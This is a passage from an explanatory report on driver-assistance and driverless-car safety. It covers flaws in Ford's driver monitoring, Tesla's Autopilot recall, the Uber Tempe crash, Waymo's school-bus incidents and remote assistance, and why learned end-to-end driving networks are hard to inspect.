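In San Antonio, the fault was in the timer, which reset to zero whenever the system detected a look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, keeping their eyes off the road 96 percent of the time without ever triggering an alert.

The San Antonio driver's final glances at the screen were each shorter than two seconds, the longest look away that federal guidelines recommend for people using in-car devices. None was alarming alone, but together they formed a dangerous pattern that the system's assessment of the driver missed. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Strictly, most of the long look that triggered the first alert came just before those 30 seconds, but even over the slightly longer period that includes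 it, he was looking elsewhere at least two-fifths of the time.

The Philadelphia crash exposed a flaw in the zones. The system tracks the direction of the driver's gaze but does not establish what the eyes are focused on in that direction. A phone held above the steering wheel lies in nearly the same direction as the road. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it cannot film the space where the phone was.

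NTSB investigators tested this in November 2024 at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. They sat a man in a stationary Mach-E and adjusted the seat, the steering column and his posture to match the picture from the crash. Ford connected a screen that showed the zone the system assigned to his gaze. He looked in turn at markers on the windscreen, markers just below it and a phone six inches long.

When the man standing in for the driver looked at the phone, the system put his gaze in the windscreen zone, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. It classified every other target correctly except a marker below the windscreen, where the result flickered between two zones because he had to move his head to see past the sideways phone. When he held no phone, the system classified a look at the top of the steering wheel as a look at the instruments. He was the only person tested and was three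 inches taller than the driver, so the test cannot establish what she was looking at, but it does show that she could have used her phone in that position without setting off an alert.

Ford can fix the timer by changing a software rule. Detecting a phone outside the camera's view is harder, and may require another camera or a better way to infer phone use from the driver's visible hands and arms. The NTSB recommended that Ford address both faults in its new vehicles.

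Ford's spokesperson, Amy Mast, replied in a statement carried by ArcaMax that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". She also called alcohol impairment a key factor. The first point is fair but limited, because the NTSB criticized the design, not a broken part. The second fits Philadelphia much better than San Antonio, where the driver who had been drinking was in the Honda and police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver. Alcohol impairment is also a reason to want a monitor that can detect it.

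### The Autopilot recall

Tesla had already tried to fix a weak driver-monitoring system across a whole fleet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

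For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria at the time. Crash data cannot show how many other drivers the warnings prompted to pay attention in time, but they do show that a driver could satisfy the monitor and still miss something visible for ten seconds.

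In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autopilot in the United States, to update their software. According to the recall notice, quoted by Teslarati, the update would make visual alerts more prominent and add checks when drivers switched on the steering function or used it away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay responsible for the car would lose access to the function.

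Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also notes that owners had to opt into part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problem, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. When the agency ran its own tests with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to a letter quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

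The 20 crashes in updated cars show that the update did not end such crashes. They may still have become rarer, but this is hard to judge without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. The test with the covered camera is stronger evidence against the monitor, although it concerns only one way of defeating it.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, but it doesn't measure whether drivers behave differently after the update. NHTSA does not appear to have announced closing the query or upgrading it to a fuller investigation, so it may well still be open.

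### Stricter tests

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The European Union has required distraction warnings, including during manual driving, in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, goes further by requiring eye-tracking for its top ratings. The NTSB compared Euro NCAP's requirements with the system in the two Fords.

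| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Alert for repeated short looks away | None | After a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone use | No detection | Detection, including some phones held at the wheel |

Under the three-second limit, the San Antonio driver would have received his last alert at least two seconds sooner. The later effect is less clear, because investigators could not reconstruct his glances between that alert and the final five seconds. If he had looked at the road for two full seconds, the count would have restarted, and his final glances, which add up to four seconds, would not have set off another warning. But a two-second look would also have given him a much better chance of noticing the Honda, which is a good reason to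 require that look.

The phone rule might not have caught the Philadelphia driver. The NTSB describes the rule as covering phones held between 9 and 11 o'clock or between 1 and 3 o'clock on the steering wheel, and she seems to have held hers at the very top, outside both ranges.

IIHS published its own protocol in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether it reacts when the driver holds a rectangular object in place of a phone. They also try to fool systems that require hands on the wheel, for instance by attaching a weight. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, has run a separate rating since 2023. Both sets of results vary widely between manufacturers. The two organisations disagree about some vehicles, but both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals. Those good relative ratings did not rule out the faults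 that the NTSB later found, so a regulator would do better to require specific behaviour, such as an alert once the driver has looked away for a fixed total time.

### Looking and noticing

Stricter monitoring might help, because drivers respond to alerts, at least briefly. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice asked the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. In Philadelphia, the system registered the driver's eyes on the road three seconds after her alert. Shorter glances away from the road are also safer. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, a hazard sometimes appeared just as drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond and had more collisions than those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds, who took 1.5 seconds and had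 none. But the participants were driving manually, and the study did not test whether alerts shorten glances over months of use.

Evidence from everyday driving is less encouraging. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using a hands-on Level 2 system got a first warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Warnings should have become rarer than that if they taught drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Perhaps drivers learn to rely on the first warning to tell them when to pay attention. If so, predictable alerts could make drivers' behavior predictable, but by getting them into the habit of doing the minimum.

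Even a perfect gaze tracker would not measure attention. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people brief clips of road scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. The viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time, although earlier research had found that people can spot such hazards in under half a second when half the scenes contain one. Supervising a reliable car is much closer to the 1 percent condition. Drivers can watch the road for longer than a brief clip, so the 57 percent figure does not apply to them directly, but expecting nothing to happen probably makes them miss more hazards too.

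Drivers may also notice a hazard and do nothing. Victor and colleagues (2018) found that some drivers who had detected a hazard ahead still expected the automation to deal with it. A camera-based monitor would have correctly classed these drivers as attentive, but it could not have detected their mistaken belief about the car. Such beliefs vary by product. In an IIHS survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems, the share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent.

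Monitoring can therefore make one part of the driver's behaviour fairly predictable. If a three-second limit worked reliably, a regulator could calculate that a car at 72 mph would travel at most about 97 metres before a driver who had looked away got an alert. The regulator would still need tests with real drivers who have used the system for months to find out how often a driver who is looking at the road will notice a stopped car and brake for it. The results might differ between systems even if their monitors were identical.

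For this reason, the NTSB regards driver monitoring as only one approach and prefers systems that keep drivers involved by design, for example by sharing the steering. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stay more engaged when the car yields easily to their steering and holds its lane a little less precisely, so that they can feel its imperfections. In NHTSA's tests, by contrast, Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off. But shared steering requires the driver to hold the wheel, which removes the appeal of a hands-free system.

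## How do remote staff and test drivers add failures of their own?

A driverless taxi has no driver for a camera to monitor, but companies still depend on people to test these cars and keep them running. Test drivers sit in the car, while remote staff work in offices, sometimes on another continent, and help when the software gets stuck. A test driver's inattention contributed to a death in Arizona in 2018. In 2026, a car illegally passed a school bus in Texas after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, remote staff fell behind because too many cars needed help at once.

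### Three different jobs

A test driver sits at the wheel of a car whose automation is still in development and takes over when the software goes wrong. A remote assistant answers queries from the software or suggests a path, but the software still steers and brakes. A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a network connection.

| | Test driver | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
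| View | The road itself | Camera pictures and a map, usually after the software asks for help | Camera pictures |
| Powers | Full control | Advice | Full control, usually at very low speed |
| Time to act | Reaction time | Several seconds, longer if requests queue | Reaction time plus network delay |
| Main weakness | Hours with little to do | Little knowledge of what came before | Out-of-date pictures or a lost connection |

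The test driver has the best view and the quickest controls, but must watch for rare errors for hours, which people do badly.

Much of what the public knows about remote staff comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. The driverless-lorry company Aurora (2026) wrote that its staff can only give information or advice, and that a lorry that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. According to Waymo's letter, its assistants wait in a pool rather than watching particular cars. When the software sends one of them a request, that assistant deals with it, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. Assistants therefore avoid the long periods of monitoring that test drivers fail to sustain, but they cannot catch an error unless the software detects some uncertainty.

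Remote assistants also have to judge a scene they have only just joined. According to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, Waymo's assistants get live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors have detected. If a bus's lights are washed out in the picture, the assistant cannot move to see them better.

Distance between remote staff and the car adds a delay, or latency. Waymo put the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) treats this difference as a safety risk, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In 300 milliseconds a car covers about six metres at 45 mph, or 1.3 metres at 10 mph. The concern is weaker for remote assistance, because an assistant needs seconds to read and answer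 a question. An extra tenth of a second matters much less than whether the scene has changed by the time the answer arrives.

Most of the companies rule out remote driving. Tesla says in its letter that it allows remote driving as a last resort. Staff can take over a car moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specialist staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

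### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph, with one test driver on board. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her after that.

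| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
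| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, who was steadily crossing the road, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

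The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The test driver was supposed to act in the meantime, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. By the end of the delay, the strongest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not permit hard braking just to soften an impact. The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

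It may have been hard to foresee that the classifications would keep changing. The effects of the one-second pause and the discarded history were much easier to foresee, because both were design rules that people at Uber could have read. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although test drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians and Uber trained them to expect them.

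The test driver could probably have prevented the crash. When the software first detected the woman, she was about 107 metres ahead, in plain view under the streetlights. A driver who responded after 2.72 seconds, the average in the takeover experiments, and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped within about 82 metres.

The test driver was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time. She looked at the same low spot for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about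 23 minutes before the crash. Even the Ford system with its five-second limit would have sounded an alarm then.

Uber recorded the driver but had no system for making good use of the recordings. Managers checked recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 test drivers breaking the phone rule, so the company had good reason to suspect that the problem was common. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

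Until that autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. A second person might well have objected to the phone, though having one would not have guaranteed attention. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that, with its braking system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the system would have worked.

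The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. When Uber resumed tests in December 2018, it had put a second person back in the car, removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's braking switched on. The Nation reported that the NTSB wanted states to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests.

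### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and rates the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents as high.

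More cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses soon emerged in Austin, Texas, where the school district documented 19. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were getting on and off buses. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend service during those hours, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, but it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

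Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes registered itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The feature and the new predictions were dangerous only in combination. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software that prioritized staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way.

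This explanation is plausible and specific, but it may not cover every case. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the defect, while the two school districts together reported about twice as many incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six incidents in that city since May, which was three months before the faulty release. Waymo's engineers found the defect while examining an increase in these incidents, which implies that some had happened before.

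The fix did not end them. On 12 January 2026, at 7:55 in the morning, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. It was a clear day. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the following preliminary sequence:

1. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.
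2. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed the bus.
4. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The software responded correctly until a human gave it the wrong answer, so a step meant as an extra safeguard seems to have turned a safe stop into a violation.

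All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites the Austin event as a reason for doubt. The objection is a good one, but it applies more to answers to factual questions than to suggested paths. When an assistant suggests a path, the software can compare it with what the sensors detect and reject it if the car would hit a cyclist. An answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the software sends the question when its own reading of the scene is uncertain. Waymo could have its cars treat a "no" about a school bus more cautiously than a "yes", for instance by checking it with a second assistant.

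Markey's office also suggests that the assistant may have lacked an American driving licence or seen outdated pictures because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely to explain the error. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's practice of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines. The Waymo was standing still and the stop arms stayed out, so a normal delay of a fraction of a second would have made no difference.

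### A second look at the fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

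Both statements could be true without showing whether encounters with buses became safer after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026. More incidents could therefore have followed the fix than preceded it, even if each encounter with a bus had become much safer. But incidents could also have occurred without citations. The first event that Waymo traced to the defect led to no citation, and schools were closed for part of the period after March.

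Waymo has identified one software defect as a cause, and the NTSB has established that one remote assistant gave a wrong answer. Investigators have not publicly explained why the assistant answered "No". The reason could have been a poor picture, a misunderstanding of the question, haste or a slip of the hand. Investigators also have not established whether the software would have kept waiting if the assistant had not answered, or how many of the other incidents after the fix involved remote staff. NHTSA's query is meant to identify the causes of those incidents. The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

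Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That may be right, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymos. But human drivers meet school buses far more often, so a fair comparison needs the number of encounters for each group.

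### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. More than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. In at least 63 cases, people had to go out and retrieve the car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

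Waymo's cars can handle dark traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But in some cases the software also sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time, a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo acknowledged that the resulting delays added to the congestion.

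A company that staffs its remote assistance for ordinary days will be short of people when one event confuses many cars at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for roughly 3,000 cars. The other numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 700 in five minutes, and the cars normally send 250 in that time. If half the fleet reaches dark junctions and asks for help within the same five minutes, 1,500 requests arrive and 800 cars are left waiting. Even with no further requests, the last of them would wait almost six more minutes while blocking a junction.

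According to Waymo, requests for confirmation contributed to the stoppage, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Some cars may have been stuck in ordinary traffic. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking one another and noted that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance handles each car separately. The power cut may also have weakened the mobile connections that remote assistance needs. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

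Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, and it is unclear from the incident how often those checks had prevented a mistake.

### What companies disclose about staffing and training

Waymo treats its ratio of staff to cars as confidential, but its published totals of 70 assistants on duty and 3,000 cars (*Advice not control*, 2026) work out at about one assistant for every 43 cars. HumanProgress (2026) takes these figures as evidence that the software handles the vast majority of situations alone. That is a fair inference, since so few people could not be driving that many cars, but the figures don't show how much depends on the assistants' answers. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Waymo wrote that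 its software resolves most requests before an assistant answers. This reduces the workload, but assistants could also learn from it that their answers rarely matter.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence and are trained in American road rules. All assistants pass a test for each type of request before they handle real ones, and they retrain every six months. Waymo measures their accuracy and how long they take, which may create pressure to answer quickly. Only its American-based Event Response Team deals with crashes. Remote staff can help after a crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

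Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours at their screens, and software is supposed to detect when they stop paying attention. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tracks its assistants' workload and will take cars out of service if it gets too high. This is a sensible precaution against a repeat of what happened in San Francisco.

Few binding rules cover this work. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, including for acceptable delay. Zoox's letter mentions California's training requirements and conditions attached to its own federal exemption. An industry consortium published voluntary guidance in 2023. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against it in 2025, before both the power cut and the wrong answer in Austin, and Waymo reported that it passed. Chinese regulators long required about one remote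 operator for every three cars, according to HumanProgress, but have since relaxed the rule.

In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill that would set standards for network delay and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and would require companies to report on their operations. The reporting requirement could be the most useful part, because figures on how often remote assistants answer wrongly would let a regulator estimate how often to expect such mistakes. A rule about location would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, since the assistant who gave it was in the United States.

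## Why can a learned driving system not be inspected like other vehicle parts?

Commuters, test drivers and remote assistants all have to make up for errors in driving software. A regulator would rather find those errors by inspecting the software, as a mechanic finds a worn brake disc. The mechanic can check the disc's thickness against the required minimum without knowing anything about the steering. Driving software has few parts that an inspector can check separately like this, and some designs have almost none.

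### A child behind a parked van

Engineers have traditionally built automated driving as a modular system with separate stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates how those surroundings will change, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end model replaces at least the first three stages with one trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path.

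Suppose a car is approaching a parked van at 40 km/h. A child is standing just beyond the van, about to cross, and only her head and one shoulder are visible. The table shows how both designs would process this scene, using invented figures.

| Stage | Result in a modular system | How an inspector could test it | In a pure end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Pedestrian, 22 metres ahead, beside the lane | Put a child-sized dummy beyond a van and note when the label appears | No label |
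| Prediction | 60 percent chance that she steps out within two seconds | Compare forecasts with recordings of real children | No separate forecast |
| Planning | Slow to 20 km/h and move left | Enter an invented child and check the path | A path, but the inspector can add a child only by altering the sensor data |
| Control | Brake pressure | Request a deceleration and measure it | Often still a separate stage |

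If a car with a modular system fails to slow down, an inspector can look for the first stage that gave a wrong result. The NTSB used the results of these stages after the Uber crash in Tempe to reconstruct how the software had classified the pedestrian. A pure end-to-end model would have left investigators with the sensor recordings and the car's path, but little evidence of what went wrong in between.

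Separate modules also make updates easier to approve. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that when the interfaces between modules are fixed, engineers can check each module against its own specification and replace it without rechecking the whole system. End-to-end models lack these interfaces, so, according to Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) in *Driving the Wrong Way*, engineers fix errors through expensive rounds of new data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

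But a modular system can pass every one of these tests and still drive badly. Ullrich and colleagues compare a motorway where traffic has backed up in one lane with a street where a school has just let out and a school bus is waiting. Perception correctly finds similar free space ahead in both scenes, but a child might run out from between parked vehicles only on the school street. Newer systems also let prediction and planning influence each other, because what other road users do depends partly on what the car does. Each value passed between the modules may then be acceptable even though the loop as a whole produces a bad decision. The modules are also often trained networks themselves, so an inspector can test their results but can't read how those results were produced.

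Splitting the driving task into modules can also make the driving worse. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that modules may discard sensor information the planner could have used. If the list of objects omits a pair of shoes visible under a van, the planner gets no information about them. This is a good reason to train the whole system together, even though doing so makes it harder to inspect.

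### What developers use in 2026

Most current designs fall between the two. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if its developers train its parts together towards the final driving plan. Many such systems still produce maps, object lists or forecasts along the way, so a regulator cannot tell from the label "end-to-end" alone how much of a system is open to testing.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid of this kind. Engineers train the model end to end, and its parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning. The model also produces a list of objects, their attributes and a map of the road, which other software can check. An inspector could look for the child in that list. But the embeddings also carry information, so a correct list is not enough to predict what the planner will do about her.

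Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warned that pure end-to-end designs risk "black box failures". Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, made a similar criticism of competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but it has also given up the fully modular approach, which it found impossible to maintain at scale.

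Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, argued in a post quoted in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined, and that training the system as one network lets engineers improve all of it at once. Teslarati reported that Tesla has also built tools to make the network interpretable and testable, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions within milliseconds. The reconstruction could show whether the network has represented the child, but the car's path might not depend on that representation.

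NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to Mercedes and other carmakers, uses an end-to-end model for the main driving and runs a second system with conventional perception and planning alongside it as a safeguard. The British company Wayve told The Robot Report that its model replaces the traditional sequence of sensing, planning and acting, and that the industry had chosen end-to-end AI. That is roughly true of how developers train these systems, but Waymo and NVIDIA both still use something outside the main model to check it.

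### No written rule for each behaviour

In January 2024, Tesla began giving ordinary customers a test version of its software, FSD V12, that used a single neural network for city streets. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code, according to the release notes cited in 42HOW's *End-to-End*. An inspector could search that code for the rule about crossing into the oncoming lane, but the network has no line that states the rule.

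In an example from Elluswamy's post, a large puddle covers the car's lane, and the car can either drive through it or move into the oncoming lane, which is normally dangerous but here is visibly empty. He argued that programmers cannot easily write down such trade-offs, while a network can learn them from examples. If he is right, the car can handle the puddle only without a written rule that an inspector could read. An inspector can still test the car on more puddles, but cannot look up how far ahead the road must be clear before the car pulls out.

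The amount of input makes a rule even harder to reconstruct. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes published by captaincaptain on a talk Elluswamy gave in October 2025, describes seven cameras that each record 36 five-megapixel images a second. Thirty seconds of this video contains about 1.5 billion patches of five by five pixels. Maps, motion data and sound bring the total to 2 billion pieces of input, according to the notes, and the network has to produce the next steering and acceleration values from them. The notes list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges of the approach.

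### Internal features that do not match human categories

An inspector often cannot find one number inside the network that rises only when a child is present. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that a network may learn more features than it has internal values to store them in, so it stores them as overlapping combinations. A single value might then rise both for a child and for a wet road surface, and the child might also raise forty other values slightly. The amount of mixing probably varies between networks.

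The researchers trained a second network on the internal values of existing end-to-end driving models to separate the features combined in those values. They then suppressed individual features linked to errors, without retraining the models. The models scored better on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable road and obeying traffic lights. This is good evidence that some of the features they found affect the driving and contribute to mistakes, but it comes from research benchmarks, and someone still has to decide what each feature means. Motional, a driverless-car developer, has worked with MIT on another way of translating internal values into concepts that people recognise.

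### Accidental cues in the training data

A network trained to imitate drivers learns which features of a scene go together with which actions. It may come to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the real reason for an action, an error known as causal confusion. The blogger qwagrox gives the example of a network that learns to brake whenever the brake lights of the car in front come on. In the recordings, the driver being imitated and the driver in front were usually both braking for a red light further ahead. The network might brake hard behind a driver who touched the pedal by mistake.

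That example is hypothetical, but Codevilla and colleagues documented a real case in 2019 with NoCrash, a set of tests for simulated cars. In their training data, a stopped car was nearly always still stopped a moment later, typically because it was waiting at a red light. The network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Some of the simulated cars then stopped and failed to set off again, with nothing in their way.

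Causal confusion is hard to detect because the accidental cue and the real cause usually appear together in tests as well. If children in the recordings mostly appear near school signs, a network could learn to slow down for the sign. It would pass tests on streets near schools but fail to slow for a child beside a van on an industrial estate. An inspector can test the sign and the child separately, but only after suspecting that the network responds to the sign.

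Guan and colleagues describe how small errors can also take the car away from what human drivers did and into positions that are rare in the training data, where the network's next error is likely to be larger. One remedy is to add artificial examples of a car recovering from a bad position, which helps with the mistakes that engineers thought to simulate.

### Updates that change behaviour elsewhere

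The earlier toy braking formula shows how fixing one situation can disturb another. At a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the program braked at 30 percent instead of 50. Suppose the training algorithm corrects this error in one step. The weight on the gap changes most because the gap was the larger number. It goes from −0.01 to about −0.0006, while the weight on closing speed goes from 0.10 to about 0.102. The program now brakes at 50 percent in that situation.

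At a gap of 60 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the old program did not brake (−0.6 + 0.6 = 0). The new one brakes at 58 percent, although the car ahead is ten seconds away. An inspector who repeated only the original test would conclude that the update had worked. Real training uses many examples at once to prevent such an obvious mistake, but the same weights still determine the response in every situation.

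In Waymo's school bus recall, a documented case from real traffic, the problem arose from the interaction between two identifiable functions, a new way of predicting traffic and an older feature for clearing the way. Separate functions therefore do not prevent such surprises, but here they let engineers trace the cause afterwards.

Mobileye's *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving* cites this problem as a reason not to rely on one huge network, in which every update has to be "carefully balanced". Mobileye sells a competing design, but the concern seems reasonable given the toy formula.

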